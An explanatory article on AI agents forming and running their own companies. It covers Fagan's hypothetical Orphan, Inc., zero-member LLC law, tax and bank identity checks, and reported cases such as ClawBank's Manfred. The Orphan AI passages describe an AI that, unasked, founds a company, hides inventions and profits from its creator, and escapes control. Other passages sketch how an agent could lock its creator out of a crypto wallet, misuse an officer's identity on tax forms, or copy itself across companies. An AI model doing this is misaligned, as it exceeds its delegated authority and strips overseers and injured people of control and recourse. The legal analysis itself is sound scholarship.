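# When an AI Forms Its Own Company: How the Creator Loses Control and Who Is Liable

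## Principals, companies and the example of Orphan, Inc.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages or payments, to reach a goal someone gave it. An AI-run company is a legal entity, such as a corporation or a limited liability company, in which an AI agent makes the decisions. It may or may not have a human owner. If the agent's goal is to earn money, setting up a company is a fairly obvious step, since a company can own property and sign contracts and software cannot. The profits may build up somewhere that the person or firm behind the agent cannot reach or does not know about. If the company injures somebody, the victim has to work out whom to sue.

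Legal scholars have written about such companies since at least 2014, mostly through hypothetical cases. The most useful is Orphan, Inc., an imaginary company in law professor Frank Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). Readers need a few legal terms to follow it.

### The legal terms

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) defines a legal person, which it calls a "legal entity", as anyone or anything that courts treat as an actor in its own right, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies qualify, but ships, animals, trees and software do not. On LoPucki's account, an algorithm is property, and however capable it is, it can own things or bind anyone to a contract only through a legal person.

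A company is a legal person that people create by filing papers with a government. In the United States, the two kinds that matter most for AI are the corporation and the limited liability company, or LLC. Shareholders own a corporation, and a board of directors usually oversees it. An LLC is more flexible because its owners, called members, can agree on who makes which decisions in a private contract called the operating agreement. Both kinds give their owners limited liability, which means that creditors normally cannot make the owners pay the company's debts.

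People often overestimate that protection. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, points out that an LLC protects members from being held liable for the company's wrongs just because they are members. It does not protect a member who personally committed the wrong. So a programmer who designs a dangerous system and releases it is probably liable for the damage, with or without an LLC.

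The word "agent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Both must agree to this arrangement under the usual American definition, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) quotes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. A purchasing manager, for example, binds her employer when she signs contracts within her authority, and she owes the employer loyalty in return.

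An AI agent may do the purchasing manager's whole job, but it is not an agent in law because it is not a person. The same Restatement, in a comment that Bayern cites, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, the user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument. The comment dates from 2006, before programs drew up business plans.

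Kolt describes today's AI agents as software that takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, under only limited human oversight. In one of Kolt's examples, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn the money into $1 million within months by trading on an online retail site. The user does not specify which sites are acceptable, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may pass work to other AI agents or found a company.

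A single AI agent can involve more than one firm. The developer trains the underlying model, the deployer builds it into a product or uses it in a business, and the user gives the instructions. One firm can fill all of these roles, but often a business rents a model from a developer it has no other dealings with. The "creator" of an AI agent is whoever built it or set it up, which is usually the deployer. These roles matter when a victim decides whom to sue, because the developer may be able to pay damages without having known what happened, and the user who did know may have no money. A California statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

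The two remaining standards of liability are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness led to the injury. Defendants are not expected to guard against dangers that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Bayern thinks a designer who sets an unreasonably dangerous autonomous system in motion could be liable under ordinary negligence. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The textbook example is the keeper of a tiger, who is liable if the tiger mauls someone, however good the cage was.

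### Parent, Inc. and Orphan, Inc.

Fagan's story begins with Parent, Inc., an ordinary corporation under human control. Parent builds a tool, Orphan AI, which searches a patent database for gaps where a new invention could link two or more existing ones. A simple example would be a connector between two devices patented by different firms. When Orphan AI finds a gap, it drafts a patent for the new invention, files it on Parent's behalf and offers licences to the businesses that own the unlinked patents. Because American law accepts only humans as inventors, Fagan stipulates that Orphan AI merely suggests the inventions and that Parent's employees process them lawfully.

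Parent also gives Orphan AI a general instruction to "generate profit". By then, Orphan AI has found several linking inventions that nobody has filed and that Parent doesn't know about. In response to the instruction, it produces a new tool to exploit them. It sets up a new entity, Orphan, Inc., which makes and sells medical diagnostic software that depends entirely on the unreported inventions. Because Orphan AI is not human, it cannot protect the underlying algorithm with intellectual property rights of its own, so Orphan, Inc. keeps the algorithm secret. Orphan, Inc. also retains the substantial profits from the software.

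Orphan AI receives an instruction that any business might give. Nobody tells it to hide anything or to break away. Fagan remarks that Parent would surely require Orphan AI to hand over whatever it earned, perhaps through a directive in the original code. Yet the money stays in Orphan, Inc., and he does not explain why such a directive was missing or failed.

Fagan sees little room for legal dispute over events before the company's founding. Orphan AI is clearly Parent's property, although its freedom of action makes it somewhat like a legal agent. He concludes that Parent takes the profit and bears the liability in either case. If Orphan AI is property, Parent is responsible for how it uses its own tool. If it is a legal agent, Parent programmed it to find gaps, file patents and sell licences, and these acts very likely fall within the authority Parent gave it.

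The example of Orphan, Inc. depends on a change in the law. An American corporation needs human beings in charge of it, and an LLC or partnership with no members may not be lawful beyond a grace period of 90 days. If those rules hold, Fagan writes, Orphan AI cannot create the company and the hypothetical ends. He therefore assumes, "(wildly?)" as he puts it, that lawmakers have changed the rules to allow entities with no legal persons as managers or owners.

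He then makes three claims about liability, in three consecutive sentences:

- Once Orphan AI has created the company and the company has begun to operate, there is a break in the chain of Parent's control.
- This break may be neither foreseeable nor avoidable by responsible programming of Orphan AI.
- A strict liability standard could nonetheless make Parent responsible for Orphan AI's acts.

Fagan does not define the break, but it can reasonably be read as the point at which the creator can no longer direct, observe or stop what the AI agent does through its company. He does not describe a victim either, so suppose that the diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient sues. Her lawyer finds a company with no human owner, director or employee, and behind it a corporation where no one has heard of the product.

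If Fagan's second claim is right, a negligence suit against Parent looks weak, because Parent took all the care anyone could have asked of it. He therefore turns to strict liability, which doesn't depend on how much care Parent took. In a footnote, he still accepts that Parent can be liable for failing to take due care in supervising or training Orphan AI. He cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for the possibility of strict liability. They would judge harm done by AI against objective standards already used in other areas of law, since software has no intentions for a court to examine.

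Fagan words these claims cautiously, writing that the break "may" be unforeseeable and that strict liability "could" apply. He discusses them only briefly because his article is about property. He calls the question of who owns what Orphan AI produces more complicated, and he answers that Parent does, because it paid for the creation of Orphan AI and would invest less in such tools if it could not keep the results.

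### Where the idea came from

The idea of an ownerless company is older than the software that might run one. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that becomes ownerless by buying back all of its own shares. Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks, later allowed a program to take payments and pay its own bills, and in 2014 Bayern argued that an LLC whose last member had left could give such a program a legal form. His example was a network of vending machines whose software hires people to restock them, and he thought it might offer lower prices because it had no need to make a profit. LoPucki was much more alarmed, and in 2018 predicted that "algorithmic entities" would do best in crime, since they have no bodies to catch or punish. LoPucki doubted part of Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes but accepted that an algorithm could control a company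 by other routes. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote about taxation in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished as *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023). Cowen observed that AI agents can create further AI agents, and that in many cases these will have no owner to tax. People might even disown a profitable AI agent on purpose and keep using its services tax-free. Fagan's article starts from Cowen's scenario but disagrees with part of it. He holds that an owner for such software can be found under ordinary property rules, and he tests those rules on the case of Orphan, Inc.

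In 2026 an AI agent named Manfred formed a US company with a tax number and a bank account, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*. Markovic reports that a draft bill in Delaware and a proposal by Argentina's president would change the law to accommodate companies run by AI.

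## Whether the law lets an AI run a company with no human behind it

In Fagan's story, Orphan AI can found its company only after lawmakers change the rules. Bayern has argued since 2014 that no such change is needed in several American states. His method relies on the flexibility of the LLC.

### The zero-member LLC

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A human founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
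2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

Only the operating agreement now governs the company internally, and it leaves the company's decisions to the software. The LLC is a legal person and the software determines what the LLC does, so no court has to accept that the software is itself a person. Outsiders can still sue the company, and the state can still regulate or dissolve it.

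Steps 1 and 3 are routine. Step 2, though it looks odd, rests on a general principle that Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Under this principle, a private agreement can adopt the output of any system as the act of the company, as long as a party can prove that output in court. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, gives the example of a business that pays its owners by a formula so complex that only the software can follow it. The result binds the owners because they agreed to be bound by it. One could object that a promise to do whatever the software decides is too vague to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce vaguer contracts and that the drafter can make the agreement as definite as necessary.

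The software could be as simple as a program that buys and resells cloud storage. It would need some way to get a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer who is authorized only to defend the company.

The dispute is over step 4. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (the "Uniform Act"), which dissolves any LLC that goes 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which an operating agreement can replace. The Uniform Act lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the list includes dissolution by a court or by the state but not the 90-day rule. The drafters' comment also describes the remaining grounds for dissolution as defaults. On this reading, a founder can use the operating agreement to override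 the 90-day rule before leaving.

New York's statute more explicitly allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia's sets no default time limit.

Bayern has a good case on the wording alone. But the drafters had other situations in mind, such as the "shelf" company, which a formation agent registers without members and keeps until a customer wants it. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from one that software runs indefinitely, and he cites no court decision on a company built by his method.

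### Corporations and partnerships

A corporation is harder to run without people because it normally has a board. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) cites the Model Business Corporation Act, on which many states base their corporation laws. The Act requires a board of one or more "individuals" and defines an individual as a natural person, meaning a human being. Delaware, which issues the most corporate charters, also requires directors to be natural persons. Bayern concluded that an autonomous corporation was impossible.

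LoPucki disagreed and tested the point. Delaware's statute requires a board unless the certificate of incorporation, the corporation's founding document, provides otherwise. LoPucki filed a certificate for "BA 230 Corporation" stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still showed the corporation in good standing. LoPucki adds that under the Model Act the shareholders can agree to abolish the board, and that a shareholder can be a company.

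The experiment shows that nobody at the registry objected. A court might, if a creditor or an injured customer ever gave it the chance.

Partnerships are doubtful for a different reason. The usual American statute defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, and scholars have disagreed about whether one survives when only a single partner is left. Robert Hillman argued from the definition that it must dissolve. Donald Weidner, who was responsible for drafting the statute, replied that this read too much into the definition, since the statute has separate articles on how partnerships break up. A partnership with no partners would be even more controversial. LoPucki avoids the problem by using companies controlled by software as the partners, which helps only if someone has already put software in control of those companies.

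### Companies that own each other, and members without power

Bayern has two fallbacks in case a court insists that an LLC must have members.

In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, each with an operating agreement that defers to the software. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, which is not human, so the 90-day clock never starts. Corporation statutes often bar voting by shares held in a circle like this, because directors once used such holdings to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes generally have no such rule. LoPucki finds Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless LLCs "questionable" but thinks the cross-owned pair probably works in all or nearly all American jurisdictions.

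The second fallback keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen more or less at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any business decision or change to the agreement requires 990 of them to meet and approve it. Twenty of the members have accepted extra money to vote no on everything. In practice, four people who like the idea could achieve the same result by requiring their own unanimous consent before anyone interferes with the software and promising each other never to give it.

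Bayern distinguishes both arrangements from a simpler one in which the founder stays on as the sole member. He calls the simpler one fragile because a sole member can normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's gains. That power is useful to a creator who wants to keep control, because it provides a legal way to regain it. A creator who has signed away the power to amend the agreement may not have that option.

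Bayern also mentions that someone could lie, by organising a memberless LLC and putting a false name on it. Operating agreements are private, so an opponent would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it, and the people behind it could rewrite the agreement in the meantime. This would make the law harder to enforce, but it wouldn't make the company lawful.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

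Other countries leave founders less room. Bayern and colleagues looked for equivalents of the zero-member LLC in three of them.

In Germany, the company form that might exist with no human behind it is the GmbH, the ordinary private limited company. A GmbH needs at least one member when it is formed but can lose that member later, for example by acquiring all of its own shares. German lawyers have debated this "Kein-Mann-GmbH", or no-man company, since 1915. Some think it can last indefinitely, but the prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) recounts a similar example that Dan-Cohen imagined in 1986, in which a corporation acquired all of its own shares, dismissed its employees and handed its management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status had barely changed.

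A central argument against a company with no human behind it is that it has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that software could now make them. But German law requires a GmbH's directors to be natural persons, so the company would still need a human director. Some lawyers challenge that rule on constitutional grounds, though they seem unlikely to succeed, because the Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule in 2016.

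Swiss law is stricter and requires every private legal entity to have a supreme governing body made up of human beings. Neither a corporation nor an LLC may own all of its own shares, whether directly or through a subsidiary. The board may let software run the business, but the directors may then be liable for the software's decisions as though they had made them personally.

The Swiss foundation looks more promising because it is a fund dedicated to a purpose and never has members. But it must have a board of at least three human trustees and a purpose that benefits somebody, and the government supervises it permanently. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, thinks a not-for-profit foundation could own an autonomous system and carry on its activities. He doubts that many people would want an ownerless entity, since those who benefit from a capable system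 will probably want a say in running it. That seems right about companies that people set up on purpose, but it doesn't apply to Orphan, Inc., which nobody at Parent chose to found.

A British company must have at least one human director. A limited liability partnership (LLP), a hybrid of company and partnership, needs no board, only two members. Both can be companies, and they could agree to treat the software's decisions as the LLP's own. Bayern and colleagues also consider what happens if both members then leave at the same moment. A member who lets an LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but here no member would be left to hold liable. Bayern and colleagues do not expect such an LLP to last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, nobody could sign its accounts, and the registrar would eventually strike it off.

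LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions, including these three, and found none that permits memberless entities. The requirement for a human in office is only a limited obstacle, however, because nominee directors hold the post for a fee and do as they are told. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. LoPucki thinks that in most of the countries that require a human representative, an algorithm could hire one, give instructions and replace anyone who refused. Switzerland and China are the exceptions, because their rules give the humans some real authority. Elsewhere the requirement provides a person to hold responsible, but that person may not know what the company is doing.

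### Why governments would struggle to stop them

LoPucki gives four reasons why such companies would be hard to prevent. The first is the number of legal forms available. A state that banned memberless LLCs would still have to deal with cross-owned LLCs, corporations without boards, partnerships between shell companies, and every form available abroad.

Second, companies can move to another jurisdiction. Under a widely accepted rule, the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal organisation wherever it does business. A company can change that place without moving anything physical, by selling its assets to a new company elsewhere, merging into one or, in some places, converting into one. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions allow companies to move both in and out by at least one of these methods. The other two, China and Japan, allow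 none. Software can also copy itself into several companies at once, so a court that revokes one company's charter leaves the others untouched.

Third, governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. In Delaware, LoPucki found, neither the person who files the papers nor the registered agent who receives legal documents has to know who controls the company. The political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that form companies for clients. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. This part of the argument is the most likely to be out of date, because it describes the situation in 2018, when a bill to make American companies disclose their owners had been before Congress for nearly a decade.

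The fourth reason is that governments make money by selling company charters. In 2005 the sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that adds restrictions loses customers to states that don't. Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC acts if they disliked his method. LoPucki replies that an amendment would achieve little until nearly every jurisdiction adopted it.

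The argument works best for a business that operates entirely online and is willing to break the law. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize a foreign company's assets in its territory and set conditions for doing business there. Most governments choose not to use these powers to police how foreign companies are organised. Orphan, Inc. sells medical diagnostic software, so it has customers who owe it money, and a court can reach those debts more easily than a criminal's digital wallet. Charter competition makes AI-run companies easy to form somewhere, but that doesn't mean they can trade everywhere without interference.

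### Would a court accept it?

LoPucki's worry depends on these companies being legally valid. Matthew Scherer thinks courts would refuse to recognise a zero-member LLC, and he criticised the idea in a series of online essays and a 2019 article in the Nevada Law Journal. Bayern quotes his objections and answers them in turn.

New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that an LLC stops being one when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section of the statute provides for LLCs without members. He adds that the body that drafts uniform state laws tells its drafters to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

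Scherer also argues that the Uniform Act recognises only member-managed and manager-managed LLCs, and that a company run by software seems to be neither. Bayern points out that the Act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. Scherer cites the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as further evidence, but this is weak because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

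His broader objection is that the result is absurd. No legislature meant to let software own property through an empty company, and judges can read a statute in light of its purpose even if its words allow that result. Bayern takes this objection more seriously, but replies that business law has absorbed strange things before, including the single-owner company, which lawyers once regarded as a loophole. He also asks how the issue would ever reach a judge. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. If a court did dissolve the company, it would have to decide whether the seller gets the house back and also keeps the money.

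The example is good, but it has no victim. If Orphan, Inc.'s software missed a patient's tumour, she would have an obvious claim. She would also have a reason to challenge the company's validity, because without a valid company the business might belong to Parent. A judge hearing her case would feel far more pressure to look beyond the company's paperwork than one hearing complaints from annoyed neighbours.

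Fagan's doubt about memberless companies depends on the same 90-day limit, and Bayern's point about default rules is a fair answer to it. Bayern adds that even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years, and that software could do this work. Bayern and colleagues are more careful, and leave open how far such a company could make new contracts. Without new contracts, it could not take on customers and would have little future as a business.

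Nobody can be sure how a court would rule on a company with no members. Two companies that own each other are a safer arrangement because they satisfy even Scherer's definition, although a judge who found the memberless company absurd might well find this absurd too. Bayern's argument needs only one state to accept either arrangement, since other states would normally defer to the law of the state where the company was formed.

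### Could Orphan AI do it alone?

Every route so far begins with a founder who is already a legal person and intends to leave. Orphan AI is not a legal person, and Parent does not intend to leave.

Delaware allows any person, partnership, association or corporation to act as an incorporator, who formally requests a corporation's creation, but software is none of these. Orphan AI could still complete the forms and pay a formation firm to file them, because an incorporator may act for someone else without telling the state who that is. The corporation must also give its registered agent the name of a human contact, who can be a hired nominee. But the formation firm has to be acting for somebody, and under the Restatement comment that Bayern cites, a computer program cannot be a principal, only its user's instrument. A court would probably treat Parent as having hired the firm.

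The same problem recurs at each later step. If Parent is the founder, Parent is the first member, and the operating agreement is Parent's agreement. Parent also owns Orphan AI, so Orphan AI has no title to itself that it could transfer to the company. Withdrawal is the hardest step. Orphan AI could send a notice in Parent's name, but an instruction to "generate profit" is a poor basis for giving up Parent's right to the profit. Without a valid withdrawal, the AI would run the company but Parent would still own it, and could assert its rights on finding out that the company exists. A corporation that has issued no shares may be in a similar position, as LoPucki notes that a few courts have treated the people who set one up as its owners.

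Orphan AI would have a better chance if it already controlled a company. LoPucki quotes Bayern's remark that legal personhood is "like fire", because anyone who has it can pass it on. Suppose Parent had earlier set up a subsidiary to license patents and let Orphan AI run it, with authority to form and leave other companies. The subsidiary is a legal person, so it could found two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw. Humans would have acted only once, at the start and for an ordinary business reason. The withdrawal could still be challenged if Parent had never authorised anything like it. Even so, this is the closest Fagan's story comes to working under current law, and whether it works depends on how much authority Parent delegated before Orphan, Inc. existed.

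## How an AI opens accounts, earns money and keeps it

In Fagan's example, Orphan, Inc. keeps the profits from its diagnostic software. To do that, it would need a tax number, somewhere to hold money and a way to pay for the computers its AI agent runs on. Fagan's article is about property and doesn't cover these steps. In spring 2026, a small American project called ClawBank announced that one of its AI agents had completed most of them.

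### What ClawBank said about Manfred

ClawBank, founded by developer Justice Conder, provides company registration, bank accounts and payment tools for AI agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank posted on X on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without any direct instruction to do so. Conder told the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had done this before. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) also reports claims that Manfred had obtained an employer identification number, which US businesses use to deal with the tax authority, and held an insured US bank account and a crypto wallet.

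The best evidence is the registration that ClawBank cited for an Ohio company called Aineko LLC, which anyone can look up in the state's public register. But a registration proves only that a company exists, not whether Manfred or Conder decided to form it or who filled in the form. The tax number and the bank account are harder to check because tax authorities and banks keep their records confidential, so outsiders have to rely on ClawBank's claims.

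Some details are hard to reconcile. Conder's statement refers to a "corporation", but the company is registered as an LLC. According to JBizNews, Manfred had mentioned in a manifesto that it had a bank account, and this was before the company existed. Software cannot be a bank's customer, so the account presumably belonged to Conder or another company. Griffin's article is dated 12 April, almost three weeks before the announcement it describes.

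The claim that nobody told Manfred to form a company matters most for Fagan's story but has the least support. In the same post, ClawBank advertised that agents using its service could now launch registered companies. An AI agent that registers a company with a tool built for that purpose is much less surprising than Orphan AI, whose makers wanted patents.

There is also no sign that Manfred had made any money. TradeBytes' *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* (2026) describes it as still preparing to trade. Conder said on video that the trading feature might arrive by the end of the month. At the time, Manfred could convert between more than 30 cryptocurrencies and move the proceeds to and from its bank account.

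ClawBank later publicised a deal between two of its incorporated agents, which it had arranged with a firm called Shodai. The agents negotiated and signed a contract that linked an ordinary legal document to a program for tracking whether each side had met its obligations. Conder said he had given them a single goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something", and they settled on a logo. Unchained's account doesn't include a price or a profit for either agent. Because both agents came from the same supplier and traded at their maker's request, the deal was a test of the software and provides little evidence of whether strangers would pay for the agents' work.

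### The people named on the paperwork

An LLC needs an organiser, who signs and files its founding papers. Manfred could have completed the form, but a legal person must take responsibility for it. Claw Times (2026), an anonymous site, says a human must co-sign the first filing, though it otherwise repeats the claim that no human directed Manfred at any step. A blogger at Rentier Digital writes that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would be liable for its breaches of contract and torts. Neither report has been confirmed, and the claim about torts is doubtful because a guarantee normally covers only the debts it names.

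The tax number is more revealing, because a company must name a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls it, when it applies for one on Form SS-4. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require this to be a human being unless the applicant is a government body. That person normally gives a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. If Aineko LLC has a tax number, the IRS should have a person's name on file, most likely Conder's.

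The responsible party also needs real power over the company's money. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* rules out anyone who is entitled to a company's property but has no authority to manage it, as well as nominees, who have limited authority to act while the company is being set up. The obedient nominee directors that LoPucki expected algorithms to hire would not qualify. So if Manfred alone, and no human, controls Aineko LLC's money, nobody can truthfully fill in the form.

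Getting an Employer Identification Number dishonestly may not be very hard. The applicant signs the IRS's *Form SS-4* (2025) under penalties of perjury, but a company that applies online receives its number in the same session and can use it immediately. That leaves little time to check whether the named person controls the company. Orphan AI, working inside Parent's systems, might find an officer's details in an old tax file and enter those.

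Bayern's zero-member LLC is a poor fit for the IRS application for an employer identification number (EIN), which requires an LLC to state how many members it has. By default, the IRS taxes the owner of a single-member LLC as if the company did not exist, and treats an LLC with two or more members as a partnership. The instructions give no default for an LLC with no members. A founder could get the EIN and then leave, but the company would have 60 days to report a new responsible party and would have nobody to name.

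The default rule also affects ordinary AI-run companies. If Conder is the only member of Aineko LLC and has not chosen a different tax treatment, Manfred's earnings go on Conder's tax return.

The IRS issues only one tax number per responsible party per day. That limit would slow down software spreading itself across many companies if each were to get its own number, but one person could still be the responsible party for 365 companies within a year.

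The bank must do its own check. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, says banks must obtain, verify and record the identities of a company customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, divides this into an ownership test and a control test. Under the control test, the company must identify one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as a chief executive. A company with no human owners would have nobody to list under the ownership test, but it would still need to name a person under the control test.

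In February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the rule so that banks no longer have to repeat the check every time a company opens another account. A new company still has to pass the check to open its first account.

Someone also has to rent or own the servers. According to an article on the crypto site Bankless, most AI platforms require an identity check and a billing account that a person tops up by hand. An agent that runs out of credit overnight stops working until someone adds more. A company with its own money can pay the bill and hold the contract in its own name. The agent could also switch to a model whose weights anyone can download. It would then no longer depend on the developer's billing system, but the model would still need a machine to run on.

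### No federal list of owners

The ownership-disclosure bill that was pending when LoPucki wrote became law in 2021 as the Corporate Transparency Act. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 32 million companies had to disclose their beneficial owners to FinCEN from January 2024. The paper also reports that, after a series of court challenges, the Treasury suspended enforcement against domestic companies in March 2025 and exempted them later that month.

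The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information it had already collected about US persons. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, roughly 20,000 of them, still have to report, and they report only their non-American owners.

An Ohio LLC therefore files nothing with FinCEN about who owns it. Banks must still check identities, although Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN says it is legally required to revise those rules too. Suppose the patient whose tumour Orphan, Inc.'s software missed wants to know who is behind the company. She may not find out from the state register. The useful names are in the bank's and the IRS's files, and she would probably need a court's help to get them. If the company never opened a bank account, that leaves only the IRS's files.

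### Bank accounts and wallets

The money in a bank account is a debt that the bank owes its customer. The bank can refuse a payment, close the account or freeze it when a court orders it to. If Parent persuaded a judge that Orphan, Inc.'s money belonged to Parent, the bank could hand it over without Orphan AI's cooperation.

A crypto wallet has a secret key, which is a very large random number, and an address calculated from that key. To spend the money at the address, the holder uses the key to digitally sign a payment instruction. Computers on the currency's network check that the signature matches the address and then record the payment, without checking who signed or whether the signer is human. Anyone with a copy of the key can therefore spend the money, while an owner without the key can't move it, even with a court judgment.

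Claw Times describes Manfred's wallet as self-custodial, meaning that no exchange or bank holds the key. If so, a court has no institution to send an order to. But the key has to be stored somewhere, and a server's administrator can usually read what is on it. A creator who still runs the server could copy the key and empty the wallet. To shut the creator out, the agent would have to move the money to a new wallet and keep its key on a machine the creator could not get into.

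Some crypto accounts are much closer to bank accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes a product that the exchange Coinbase launched in June. Users connect their existing Coinbase account and set spending limits, and the AI agent trades within those limits. Coinbase knows who the customer is and can stop the agent. Its earlier toolkit, AgentKit, let developers give agents wallets.

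Money in a crypto wallet can be traced and sometimes frozen, even when the wallet's key is secret. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the money without knowing whose it is. The largest companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a dollar, can freeze the tokens at a given address. A business that needs dollars usually has to go through an exchange or bank that asks for identification. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for Orphan, Inc.'s software in bitcoin, so the company would need a bank account to collect its revenue, although it could then move the profits into a wallet.

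### Services that form companies for AI agents

Four weeks after ClawBank's announcement, the business banking firm Meow began selling a similar service. As Arvanaghi (2026) describes it in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, the service lets an AI agent form an LLC, corporation or partnership in any US state, then open an account, issue a card and send an invoice, all in one conversation. By default the agent cannot move money on its own. The customer has to switch on each kind of transfer and can set daily limits. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* gives the examples of an online shop that might allow large payments with few approvals and a more cautious firm that might require human sign-off.

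*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes how Meow's Bryce Crawford tried the service with Claude. The agent asked what kind of company to form, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. Crawford answered the last question by giving a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie to an identity-checking firm, which kept them from the model. Crawford calls this "the only human-touch step". The agent filed the papers in Delaware and applied for the tax number, and Meow's partner bank then reviewed the application. Companies with unusual ownership may get a closer review, and this would presumably apply to two companies that own each other.

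Meow also recommends a separate LLC for every AI agent. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, argues that this keeps the books simple, limits what a lawsuit can reach and caps what a malfunctioning agent can spend. The operator's parent company usually owns each LLC outright. Crawford writes that each additional LLC takes another fifteen minutes, but overlooks the IRS's limit of one tax number a day.

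Clawprint is an add-on for AI agents, available through ClawHub, a site that distributes such add-ons. It offers each agent a Wyoming LLC with a tax number and an insured bank account. A human "sponsor" passes a one-time identity check and is the legal owner. ClawHub itself flags the add-on as suspicious.

These sales pitches are good evidence only of what the firms offer, which is an AI-run company with an identified human owner. That is very different from Orphan, Inc. The weak point is that the owner proves their identity once, at the start. If the owner then lets the agent make transfers and stops reading the statements, the agent can send the company's money wherever the limits allow.

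### Whether an AI agent can earn enough

An AI agent with a company and a wallet still has to earn enough to cover its costs if nobody else will pay them. *Project Vend* describes an early attempt that lost money. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing firm Andon Labs did the physical work. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

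Anthropic tried again later in 2025 with newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. It reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. But Anthropic supplied the premises and most of the customers, and a profit on snacks doesn't show that the shop could have paid for its own computing.

The entrepreneur Nat Eliason gave an agent called Felix the goal of making a million dollars. In March 2026 the host of the Bankless podcast said in *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026) that Felix was already 10% of the way there. That would be about $100,000, but a podcast host's remark is less reliable than financial accounts, and it doesn't show how much was profit. Eliason's involvement may also have helped, since his followers are potential customers.

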